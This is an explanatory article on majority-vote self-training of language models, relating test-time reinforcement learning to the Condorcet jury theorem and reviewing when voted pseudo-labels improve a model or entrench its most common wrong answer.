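# The Condorcet jury theorem and the limits of majority-vote self-training in language models

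## How majority-vote self-training works and what the jury theorem says

Majority-vote self-training is a method of improving a language model using questions without an answer key. The model responds to each question many times, a short program finds the most common final answer, and training then makes that answer more likely. The method is attractive because answer keys cost money. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that new or specialised fields may lack both labelled data and any reliable way to check a response.

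A model that trains on its own answers might learn its own mistakes. A theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 gives one reason to hope otherwise. If every juror is right more often than not, and the jurors judge independently, then a large enough jury deciding by majority is almost certain to be right. By the same algebra, a large jury is almost certain to be wrong if its independent jurors are each wrong more often than not. The theorem can therefore count for or against majority-vote self-training, depending on facts about the model that the vote does not reveal.

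### From a question to a pseudo-label

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At every step, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that ends the response. For majority voting, the software picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) would give essentially the same response on every run, which would make voting pointless. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1, the pick follows the model's own probabilities; lower values favour the most probable tokens, and a value close to zero amounts to greedy decoding.

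Small differences early in a response can grow, so two attempts at the same maths problem may set up the algebra differently and arrive at different numbers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) note in *Certified Self-Consistency* that on many benchmarks a single greedy response beats a single random one, so random sampling helps only when the results are combined. A sample is one complete response drawn at random, including its reasoning. Many papers call this a rollout.

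Two samples almost never match word for word, so the program needs a rule that reduces each one to a final answer, such as the number in the box at the end of a worked solution, and treats "0.5" and "1/2" as the same answer. The matching rule in *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) takes no account of which answer is correct, since otherwise that knowledge would affect the count. The same paper breaks ties at random, while the pseudo-code in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Python's standard counter, which returns whichever tied answer came first.

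Suppose a model answers one question 16 times, giving "12" seven times, "18" four times, "6" three times, and two other answers once each. The program uses 12 as a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.

There are two main ways to train on it. The older one is fine-tuning: keep the seven samples that end in 12, throw away the other nine, and train the model to reproduce the seven texts as though a teacher had written them. Zuo and colleagues trace this variant to work by Huang and colleagues in 2022. The newer one is reinforcement learning, in which each sample earns a numerical reward and the update makes high-reward responses more probable. *TTVS* (2026), a later variant, has a compact notation for the rule. Write aᵢ for the answer of sample i and y* for the pseudo-label. Then:

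y* = the answer that the largest number of the aᵢ equal

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise

Zuo and colleagues called this second approach test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because they applied it to the unlabelled test questions. For each question, they draw 64 samples for the vote, at temperature 0.6 for most models, and train on 32 of them. Wang and colleagues study a similar method that trains on pairs of samples, in which the winner matches the vote and the loser does not.

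These rules do not use the true answer. If the correct answer to the example question is 18, the four samples that found it earn 0 and the seven that gave the same wrong answer earn 1. Fine-tuning in its simple form uses labels fixed once, from the original model. Reinforcement learning takes new votes from the updated model during training, so the result of each vote changes the model that produces the next one.

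### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's result fell largely into oblivion after his death, and Duncan Black's rediscovery of his work in 1958 brought it back to political science. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, give the modern statement. It has three premises:

- The group chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct.
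- Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half.
- The votes are independent: learning that one voter was right does not change the odds that another was.

Given these, the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, which rule out ties) and tends to 1.

The probability itself comes from the binomial formula. With n voters, n odd, the majority is right when at least (n + 1)/2 of them are right, so

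P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here h is the number of voters who are right, C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose those h voters, and pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ is the probability that a particular set of h voters is right and the rest are wrong. For three voters with p = 0.6, the sum has two terms. Exactly two voters are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single voter.

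| Number of voters | Majority right when p = 0.6 | Majority right when p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The middle column climbs to 1 because of the law of large numbers. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare the voters to repeated tosses of one coin biased toward the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct votes settles near p, and if p is above one half, a share near p is a majority. The spread around p shrinks as voters are added. With 11 voters, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is wider than the gap of 0.10 between 0.6 and one half, so wrong majorities are common. With 101 voters, the standard deviation is about 0.05, so a wrong majority requires a shortfall of two standard deviations, which happens about one time in fifty.

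How far p is above 0.5 matters as much as the number of voters. At p = 0.51, a jury of 101 is right only about 58 per cent of the time, and it would need about 10,000 voters to reach the 98 per cent accuracy that 101 voters achieve at p = 0.6.

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves the steady rise with an argument that also explains the right-hand column. Adding two voters to an odd-sized jury can change the verdict only if the existing majority is a single vote. The new voters correct the verdict if that majority was wrong and both of them are right, and they spoil it if the majority was right and both of them are wrong. The ratio of corrected to spoiled verdicts is p to 1 − p. At p = 0.6, the new voters correct three verdicts for every two they spoil, so each enlargement makes the jury more accurate. At p = 0.4, they correct only two for every three they spoil, so accuracy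 falls as the jury grows.

Grossi leaves the case of p below one half to students as an exercise, but for self-training it matters as much as the case above one half. A voter who is right with probability 0.4 is wrong with probability 0.6, so the same calculation applies with "right" and "wrong" swapped, and every entry in the last column is 1 minus the entry beside it. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, states this mirror rule for repeated calls to a single model, where repetition on a fixed question favours whichever answer was already more likely. The outcome flips at exactly one half, which *Odds Law* (2026) describes as a phase transition. At that point the votes carry no information, and a jury of any size does no better than a coin toss.

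If a question has two possible answers and a single sample is right with probability p = 0.6, a majority vote of 64 samples gives a correct pseudo-label about 95 per cent of the time. If p = 0.4, the same vote gives a wrong pseudo-label about 95 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues prove a general version, in which m is the number of samples and g is the distance between p and one half. When p is above one half, the chance of a wrong pseudo-label is at most exp(−2mg²); when p is below one half, it is at least 1 − exp(−2mg²). More sampling therefore makes the label more stable in both cases, but more likely to be correct only when p is above one half. The bound is loose for small m, but it tightens exponentially as m grows. With p = 0.6, it allows an error rate of 0.28 at 64 samples, where the exact figure is about 0.05, and 0.006 at 256 samples.

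Dietrich and Spiekermann are wary even of the theorem's optimistic conclusion, that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. They consider this untenable for real groups and suggest that theorems implying it might count as arguments against their own premises.

### What "majority" and "accuracy" mean here

Condorcet's jury had two options, but a maths problem has any number of possible wrong answers, so an answer can win without a majority, which is more than half of the votes. It needs only a plurality, which is more votes than any other answer. In the example above, 12 had a plurality with seven votes out of sixteen. When machine-learning researchers write "majority voting", they nearly always mean the plurality rule; *Best-of-Majority* (2025), for instance, defines it as selecting the answer that occurs most often.

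Under plurality voting, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. If it has 40 per cent of the probability, it loses to a single wrong answer with 60 per cent, but it can win if several wrong answers share that 60 per cent. Six correct samples out of sixteen, for example, win if the other ten are spread evenly over five wrong answers, but lose if all ten agree. In 2001, List and Goodin extended the jury theorem to votes with more than two options. For open-ended questions, the result therefore depends on whether the correct answer is the one the model is most likely to give. When there are only two options, that requires a probability above one-half.

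The p in the theorem is per-question accuracy, the probability that a single sample answers one particular question correctly. Published results usually give pass@1, the average accuracy of a single sample over a whole benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Zuo and colleagues estimate pass@1 by drawing 16 responses per question and taking the share that are correct. A pass@1 of 60 per cent can be read as p = 0.6, with voting pushing accuracy toward 100 per cent, only if every question has the same p.

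One of Liu's examples shows how wrong the inference can be. In a set of two-option questions, three-fifths have a per-question accuracy of 0.8 and two-fifths have 0.3, so the average is 0.60, which is above one half. Under the binomial formula, voting accuracy rises to about 0.63 with five votes, then falls back toward 0.60 as more votes are added, because the vote ends up right on every question in the easier group and wrong on every question in the harder one. Something similar happens in practice. Liu cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the voting accuracy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on multiple-choice physics questions first rose and then fell as they added calls.

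As samples accumulate, the accuracy of majority voting approaches a ceiling, which is the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the modal-hit rate and compare it with coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sample is correct. Coverage never falls as samples accumulate. If a model answers a question correctly only 5 per cent of the time, the chance that 64 samples include a correct answer is about 96 per cent, but that answer will hardly ever win the vote unless the errors are spread across many different wrong answers.

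The gap between how often the vote is right and how often a correct answer appears among the samples can be modest. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) pools three models on the same 150 questions, with 16 responses each. The vote was right in 78.4 per cent of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7 per cent. The study involved only choosing among answers, but training on those votes would have rewarded a wrong answer and given the correct samples no reward in roughly one case in eleven.

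A large reported gain in pass@1 doesn't necessarily mean a higher modal-hit rate, because training can raise pass@1 without changing which questions the model's most common answer gets right. For example, if training raises accuracy on a two-option question from 0.6 to 1.0, pass@1 goes up, but the majority vote was already correct.

### Which premises survive

Some of Condorcet's premises carry over to self-training better than others. The restriction to two options is the least troublesome, because the plurality version of the theorem allows more. Competence is a bigger problem because it must hold for each question, and whoever runs the training does not know on which questions it fails. Wang and colleagues stress that a wrong answer with a decisive lead can look as reliable as a right one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan assume that samples are independent once the question is fixed, and they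 prove that the vote then finds the model's most common answer, which may not be the true one.

In self-training, unlike in Condorcet's jury, the verdict also changes the voters. Each update alters the model that supplies every vote, so p can change, both on this question and on others. Some researchers expect training to move the model toward the truth. Others expect it to entrench whatever answer the model already gave most often. A further objection is that repeated samples from one model are not independent voters. The disagreement is over which of Condorcet's premises hold when all the voters are samples from one model, which then trains on the result.

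## The view that training on the vote moves a model toward the truth

Zuo and colleagues write that a model trained on its own majority vote "lifts itself up by its own bootstraps". Researchers who expect the vote to lead toward the truth reason that a vote over many samples is more accurate than one sample, and that training on the winning answer makes a single sample about as accurate as the vote used to be. A vote among the improved model's samples would then be more accurate again, so the next labels would be better.

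When a question has more than two possible answers, majority-vote self-training can work even if the model starts out answering it correctly much less than half the time. The method would be of little use if it worked only on questions the model already answers correctly more than half the time.

### Why a lead is enough

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved the many-answer version of the jury theorem. In their setting, exactly one of k options is correct, and each voter independently picks option j with probability pⱼ. If each voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any single wrong option, the correct option is the most likely to win the plurality, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

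Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.30 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.10. A single sample is wrong 70 per cent of the time. In a vote of 64 samples, however, the right answer gets about 19 votes on average and each rival gets 6 or 7. For the gap between the right answer and any one rival:

average gap = n(p₁ − p₂) = 64 × 0.20 = 12.8 votes

standard deviation = √(n[(p₁ + p₂) − (p₁ − p₂)²]) = √(64 × 0.36) = 4.8 votes

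A wrong answer therefore has to exceed its expected result by more than two and a half standard deviations to tie with the right one. Even with seven wrong answers competing, the right answer wins about 97 per cent of these votes. With 256 samples, it loses less than once in a million.

As before, the errors have to be scattered, because a single wrong answer with probability 0.35 would win the larger votes instead. When the errors are spread evenly, any accuracy above 1/k is enough for the correct answer to win them.

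When one option is only slightly more probable than its rivals, it needs many voters to win reliably. List and Goodin calculate that an option with probability 0.40, against rivals at 0.35 and 0.25, wins outright 41 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 69 per cent with 101 and 96.5 per cent with 1,001. Their theorem describes the limit as the number of voters grows, and does not establish that every increase makes the option more likely to win. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann offer that steady rise only as a conjecture.

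So the hopeful view requires wrong answers to be spread across many different values. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) hypothesize in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do. This is a natural guess for arithmetic, because every correct method of solving a problem gives the same number, while mistakes at different steps tend to give different numbers.

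### From voting to training on the vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested voting without any training. They showed each model a few worked examples, drew 40 responses per question and took the most common answer, a method they named self-consistency. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM scored 56.5 per cent with a single greedy response and 74.4 per cent with the vote. Weaker models gained less on the same problems. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent. Another task had two possible answers and asked whether a coin was still heads up after four chances to flip it. UL2 scored 50.4 per cent alone and 50.5 per cent with voting, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for voters who are guessing.

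They also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to the response. This scored 74.1 per cent on GSM8K, no better than counting every vote equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its responses. Agreement between samples gave information about correctness that the probability of an individual sample did not.

Later in 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, sampled 32 responses from PaLM to each question in a training set. They fine-tuned the model on the responses that agreed with the majority vote and tested it on separate questions. On GSM8K, single-response accuracy rose from 56.5 to 73.5 per cent, just below the original model's vote at 74.4, and the new model's vote reached 82.1. One round of training thus improved both single responses and the vote, as the loop requires.

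The result held reasonably well elsewhere. A single response from the trained model scored higher than the original model's majority vote on three of the six benchmarks, and lower by two points or less on the other three.

Huang and colleagues found that, on the GSM8K training questions, winning answers with more votes were more often correct. Their method trains on every response that agrees with the winner, so a question on which 30 of 32 responses agree supplies 30 responses, while one on which only 8 agree supplies 8. Reliable labels therefore get more weight in training, even though nobody has checked them, which helps explain why the wrong labels did so little damage. This protection depends on the link between agreement and correctness, which the comparison establishes only for one model on fairly easy problems.

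Most of the gain depended on training on the reasoning in the kept responses. When Huang and colleagues trained on the winning answers without the reasoning, GSM8K accuracy rose only to 61.6 per cent, less than a third of the full gain.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues took the vote once, before training began, whereas TTRL, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in April 2025, takes a new vote each time training returns to a question. Each vote uses 64 responses, of which 32 are kept for training. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) turns the reward of each of these 32 responses into an "advantage" by subtracting their average reward and dividing by their standard deviation. The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

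Training reinforces each matching response most strongly when the winning answer is still uncommon. Suppose 8 of the 32 responses match the pseudo-label. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all 32 match, every advantage is zero and the question has no further effect on the model.

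The appendix to *PowerFlow* (2026) gives a simplified model of repeated updates. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's chance of winning the vote and β sets the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the right answer starts at 0.30 and its seven rivals at 0.10 each. With 64 votes and β set to 1, the right answer's probability rises to 0.53 after one round, then to 0.75, 0.89 and 0.96. A wrong answer with the same lead would rise in the same way, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right.

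Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark, using the test questions without their answers. AIME 2024 and AMC are sets of problems from American school competitions, and AIME is the harder set. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives average single-sample accuracy, in per cent, before and after training for five of the models.

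| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (without extended reasoning) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

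The gains in mathematics are large and appear in more than one family of models. They are also much larger than the variation between runs that Zuo and colleagues report on their code page, where three runs ended with greedy scores of 43.3, 43.3 and 46.7 per cent, a difference of one question out of AIME's 30. But not every model improved on AIME; Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8 per cent to zero.

The hopeful view gets the least support from GPQA-Diamond. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent, and the largest gain in the table is 4.9 points. The many-answer theorem suggests a reason. Guessing would score 25 per cent on four-option questions, so a model at 29 per cent may favour the correct answer only slightly on many questions and not at all on others. In List and Goodin's calculations, a correct option at 0.26, against rivals at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, wins outright only 27 per cent of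 the time with 51 voters. Wrong votes can also be split among only three options, which makes it easier for one of them to win. The two models that started highest on GPQA-Diamond gained the most, as this explanation predicts, but six models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Doing better than the starting vote

Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model's single samples are more accurate than the original model's vote, not just equally accurate. If training only concentrated each question's probability on the answer that already led, single-sample accuracy could never exceed the original modal-hit rate, the share of questions on which the original model's leading answer was correct. A model that ends up clearly above that rate must have switched from a wrong leading answer to the right one on some questions.

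They drew 16 responses per question at intervals while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, and tracked the responses' average accuracy and the accuracy of their majority vote. Both rose, and the average ended more than 20 points above where the vote had started. They then repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 64 responses per question, which gives a steadier estimate of the vote. The trained model's average accuracy was higher than the original model's vote accuracy on every benchmark they compared, and the trained model's vote was more accurate still.

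Huang's model had already passed its own starting vote on three benchmarks, so Zuo and colleagues overstate the contrast with TTRL when they call that vote the ceiling for older self-training methods such as Huang's. Their point that TTRL takes new votes as the model changes is better supported. The error bound of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, shows that extra samples cannot correct a wrong leading answer, but it applies only to a fixed model. The share of questions with a wrong leading answer can fall from one update to the next.

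When a wrong answer gets the most votes on a question, training on that question's votes rewards the wrong answer. The model can then correct its answer only if learning carries over from other questions. For instance, it might apply a method that it practised on questions where the vote was right. Zuo and colleagues also argue that rewards can be mostly accurate even when the label is wrong, and they report gains on benchmarks the model did not train on.

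"TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning" also compares TTRL with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was rewarded for matching the true answers to MATH-500. The paper treats this as the practical upper limit, since the model trains directly on the test with its answer key. TTRL's accuracy curve came close to it, so for this model and benchmark, replacing the answer key with votes lowered accuracy only slightly. The TTRL-trained model reached 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, so most of the votes late in training were probably correct, and the comparison is weaker evidence about questions as hard for the model as AIME's.

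### When TTRL fails, according to its designers

Zuo and colleagues name poor training settings as one of two causes of failure. In their unsuccessful runs on AIME 2024, the entropy of the model's output (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) stayed high throughout. Temperature and the number of passes over the questions both mattered. They used 10 passes for MATH-500 and 80 for AIME 2024, reasoning that small, hard sets need more exploration. They also list collapse as a risk that TTRL inherits from reinforcement learning.

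The other cause is a lack of relevant knowledge in the starting model. To test this, they divided MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level, and by 43.2, 40.0, 26.2 and 16.8 points on the levels above it. The gains shrank as the questions got harder, which fits their explanation. But even the hardest level improved, from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show at what point training begins to do harm.

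Neither cause identifies the most worrying case under the jury theorem, in which a model knows a good deal about a topic but still favours one particular wrong answer. Difficulty is only a rough proxy for this case, because the vote can be correct on a hard question if the model's errors are scattered, and wrong on an easier one if they concentrate on a single answer.

The same experiment suggests that the headline gains may overstate how much the model's mathematics improved. Before training, the model solved only 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems, compared with 36.3 per cent of those at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and after training they averaged 624. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably failing some of them for reasons other than mathematics, such as running out of tokens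 or never stating a final answer in the required form. If so, some of the improvement came from learning to finish responses properly. The starting vote would also have been easier to beat, because unfinished responses cannot contribute a usable answer. This wouldn't explain all of the gains, since models that already scored well, such as Qwen3-8B, also improved.

### Vote labels against true labels

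The most striking recent result for this view is in *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They trained three Qwen3 models on labels taken from votes and compared them with models trained on true labels by an existing method. Averaged over five mathematics competitions, the vote-trained models scored slightly higher: 40.1 against 39.7 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters, 58.6 against 58.4 at 4 billion, and 62.6 against 61.7 at 8 billion. Before this training, the models scored 34.6, 56.0 and 58.6 per cent.

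The true-label method is on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The student writes a response in the model's ordinary mode. The teacher runs in "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, and its prompt also includes the correct solution. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token, which gives far more detailed guidance than a single reward for the whole response.

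TTPO replaces the correct solution in the teacher's prompt with the winner of a 64-sample vote, but it changes several other things as well:

- It applies the teacher's guidance only to responses that match the vote, and uses GRPO to penalise the others. OPSD has no penalties.
- It trains on eight responses per question, four that match and four that don't, where OPSD uses one.
- It gives more weight to tokens where the student still has something to learn, and restricts the penalties to the half of the tokens that look most like confident mistakes.

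The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the labels, and some of the other changes clearly mattered. When Wang, Lu and colleagues applied the penalties to every token, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored below OPSD on all three benchmarks they checked. When they gave the teacher no answer, the same model still scored 45.8 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 46.5 with the voted answer and 37.8 before training. Most of the gain evidently did not depend on telling the teacher the voted answer. The leads over OPSD are also small, and each method's published score is the best of several checkpoints.

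Wang, Lu and colleagues ran a closer test by giving TTPO itself the true answers. When trained directly on the AIME 2026 questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with votes than with true labels, even though the votes were wrong on about 85 per cent of the questions. They attribute the result to how many responses earn a reward. On questions this hard, so few responses match the true answer that true labels leave the method with almost nothing to train on. If a share f of the responses match the label, GRPO gives each of the others an advantage of −√(f/(1 − f)). When one response in 64 matches the true answer, that advantage is −0.13, and the teacher has only one response to guide. When 16 of the 64 match the voted answer, it is −0.58, and there are 16 to choose from.

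Their record of a training run on another competition, HMMT 2026, supports the loop better. The average accuracy of a single response rose to that of the starting vote, and the vote's own accuracy rose at the same time. Zuo and colleagues had reported the same pattern, although here single responses did not clearly exceed the starting vote.

Wang, Lu and colleagues also ran TTRL on the same three models and tested them in thinking mode. The models' average accuracy over three competitions rose from 38.0 to 40.2 per cent, from 57.4 to 58.8 and from 60.7 to 63.0. The researchers updated only a small set of added weights and used different settings, so this is not a direct replication of the 2025 experiments. Still, gains of about two points are much smaller than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 27 points on AIME 2024, which suggests that much of the earlier improvement depended on the starting model and the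 test conditions.

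## The view that training on the vote fixes the model's most common answer

A model can become more accurate than its own starting vote only if its most common answer changes from wrong to right on some questions. Many researchers expect that to be rare. In their view, training on the vote mostly concentrates a model's probability on the answers it already favoured, an effect they call sharpening. Sharpening would make the most common answer to a question harder to change, whether it is right or wrong.

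*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this view. "Unsupervised RLVR" is reinforcement learning that replaces checked answers with an automatic signal, such as the model's agreement with itself. Yuxin Zuo, the first author of the TTRL paper, also led this project, so the two views come from overlapping groups of researchers.

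### One round of training

The derivation starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Here the reference is the model at the start of the round. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

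Suppose the winning answer has probability p before the round and q after it. Responses that give this answer earn 1 and all others earn 0, so the average reward is q. Moving probability around among the winning responses, or among the losing ones, would increase the penalty without adding any reward. At the optimum, both groups therefore keep their internal proportions, which leaves only q to choose. The quantity to maximise is

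q − β[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

so the round multiplies the winner's odds by e^(1/β). Solving for q gives the formula of He and colleagues:

q = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The update rule does not use the true answer. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the right answer has 0.35, and other answers share the remaining 0.25. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the answer that wins the vote by about 2.72.

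| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The right answer starts only five points behind, but after three rounds it has almost no chance of winning a 64-sample vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the result to an echo chamber, because each win increases the wrong answer's share of the next vote.

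*Co-RL* (2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, majority-vote rewards push a model's accuracy up when it is above one half and down when it is below. A model at exactly one half stays there on average, but any small lead for one answer moves it further toward that answer. The outcome of training therefore depends on which side of one half the model starts, as the outcome of voting does in Condorcet's theorem.

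The example's β of 1 is far higher than the values used in practice. When He and colleagues added a KL penalty to their own training runs, they gave it a weight of 0.005, at which the formula multiplies the odds by e^200. By default they used no penalty. At such values the optimum of a single round is already near-certainty. Real training is slower only because each update covers a small part of the distance to that optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

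### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues then repeat the round. They assume that the same answer wins every vote and that every update raises its share, and they prove that the winner's probability then tends to 1. The final model gives only the original model's responses that end in the winning answer, and the different lines of reasoning that lead there keep their original proportions.

The shortfall from 1 is eventually multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round. In the example it falls from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07, and the ratio between successive values approaches e^(−1), or about 0.37. This rate requires every update to reach its optimum. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance to its optimum, the shortfall eventually shrinks by about 6 per cent per update instead of 63.

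For a whole benchmark, the theorem implies that single-sample accuracy ends at the original modal-hit rate. This rate is usually higher than the initial single-sample accuracy, so sharpening can explain large gains without any new ability. However, experiments have also produced final accuracies well above and far below the modal-hit rate, which sharpening cannot explain.

He and colleagues report a case of the former themselves. They measured the starting vote of two models with 1,024 samples per question, enough to bring its accuracy very close to the modal-hit rate. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 37.3 per cent and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8. After TTRL, their single samples scored 48.9 and 68.1. (The text gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to those that Zuo and colleagues reported for AMC.) Sampling error in a vote of 1,024 cannot explain gaps of 12 and 17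 points, so the theorem's assumption of a constant winner must have failed on some questions.

### When the winner can change

The argument for a stable winner is that, with enough samples, the vote picks the model's most common answer, and training then raises that answer's probability, so it stays the most common. He et al. checked this by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answers kept their lead throughout, rising from between 7 and 15 per cent of the samples to between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent after 50 steps.

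The check favoured this view because it removed the two most likely causes of a change in the most common answer. One is sampling noise. He and colleagues normally use 8 samples per vote and consider that reasonably stable, but it is not stable on close questions. In the example above, if the other answers are too scattered to win, the right answer beats the wrong one in about 44 per cent of 8-sample votes. That falls to 32 per cent with 64 samples and 3 per cent with 1,024. Training on each vote the right answer wins raises its probability, so a few early wins can make it the most common answer.

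In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a question with ten options, the top two close at the start, and votes of 8 samples. The runner-up became the permanent winner in 30 per cent of runs. In the simplest version of their theory, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the outcome depends on the size of the initial gap between the top two scores relative to the noise from the early votes. Smaller training steps average over more votes before one answer wins permanently, so they favour the initial leader. The noise does not depend on which answer is correct, so a correct answer with a narrow lead can also lose it.

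In a real network, the answers' scores all depend on shared weights, so an update that lowers the score of an unpopular answer also changes the scores of the top two, and it may lower one more than the other. The runner-up can therefore overtake the leader even without any noise. Hwang and colleagues tested the fuller theory on multiple-choice questions with three models. Their forecasts, fixed before training, predicted the winning answers better than a simple statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

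They also found that once an answer reached a probability of 95 per cent, no other answer overtook it on any of the 1,792 questions they followed. A proof in *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, is consistent with this finding. It bounds the chance that a leading answer loses its place over a given number of rounds once probability is strongly concentrated on it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fall in how often a question's pseudo-label changes as a related warning sign.

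The other cause of a change in the most common answer is training on different questions, which the single-problem check excluded by design. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), 13 of 66 hard MATH-500 problems whose most common answer was wrong had a correct one after 20 steps of ordinary training on many problems. The first assumption is a fair approximation for a question with a clear leader, trained alone, but a much weaker one for questions with close votes or questions trained alongside others.

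### When an update fails to help the winner

The second assumption must require more than a share that rises at every update, because such a share can still stall. For example, a share that goes 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on never passes 0.60. In the appendix, He and colleagues therefore require each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum.

With GRPO, training on the vote still moves the model toward always giving its most common answer, but the last stage is slower than the theorem suggests because a unanimous vote has no effect on the model. With 8 samples, 66 per cent of votes are unanimous when the most common answer has a probability of 0.95, and 92 per cent are unanimous when it has a probability of 0.99.

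The choice of reference model matters more. The theorem assumes that the reference is reset at the start of every round, so the penalty never limits the total movement. If the reference stays fixed at the original model, every round has the same optimum as the first. In the example with β = 1, the wrong answer's probability would stop at 0.64 and the right answer's at 0.21, however long training continued. The theoretical analysis in *SIMIT* also finds that, with a fixed reference, majority-vote rewards make a correct minority answer less likely, but extra updates alone do not eliminate it. For training with true rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a limiting success rate that depends on the reference model's success rate.

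The penalty can prevent collapse only if it is strong enough. At a weight of 0.005, the odds could still grow by a factor of e^200, even with a fixed reference. When He and colleagues tried that weight, it delayed their model's collapse by only about 40 steps.

Another way to counteract the most common answer is to reward variety directly. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse terms that pull a model's probabilities back toward an even spread. If the term is below a certain strength, the model still commits to whichever answer was most common at the start. A stronger term can keep the right answer among the samples. But they prove that a term which treats all answers alike doesn't change their order, so if a wrong answer is the most common, it remains so.

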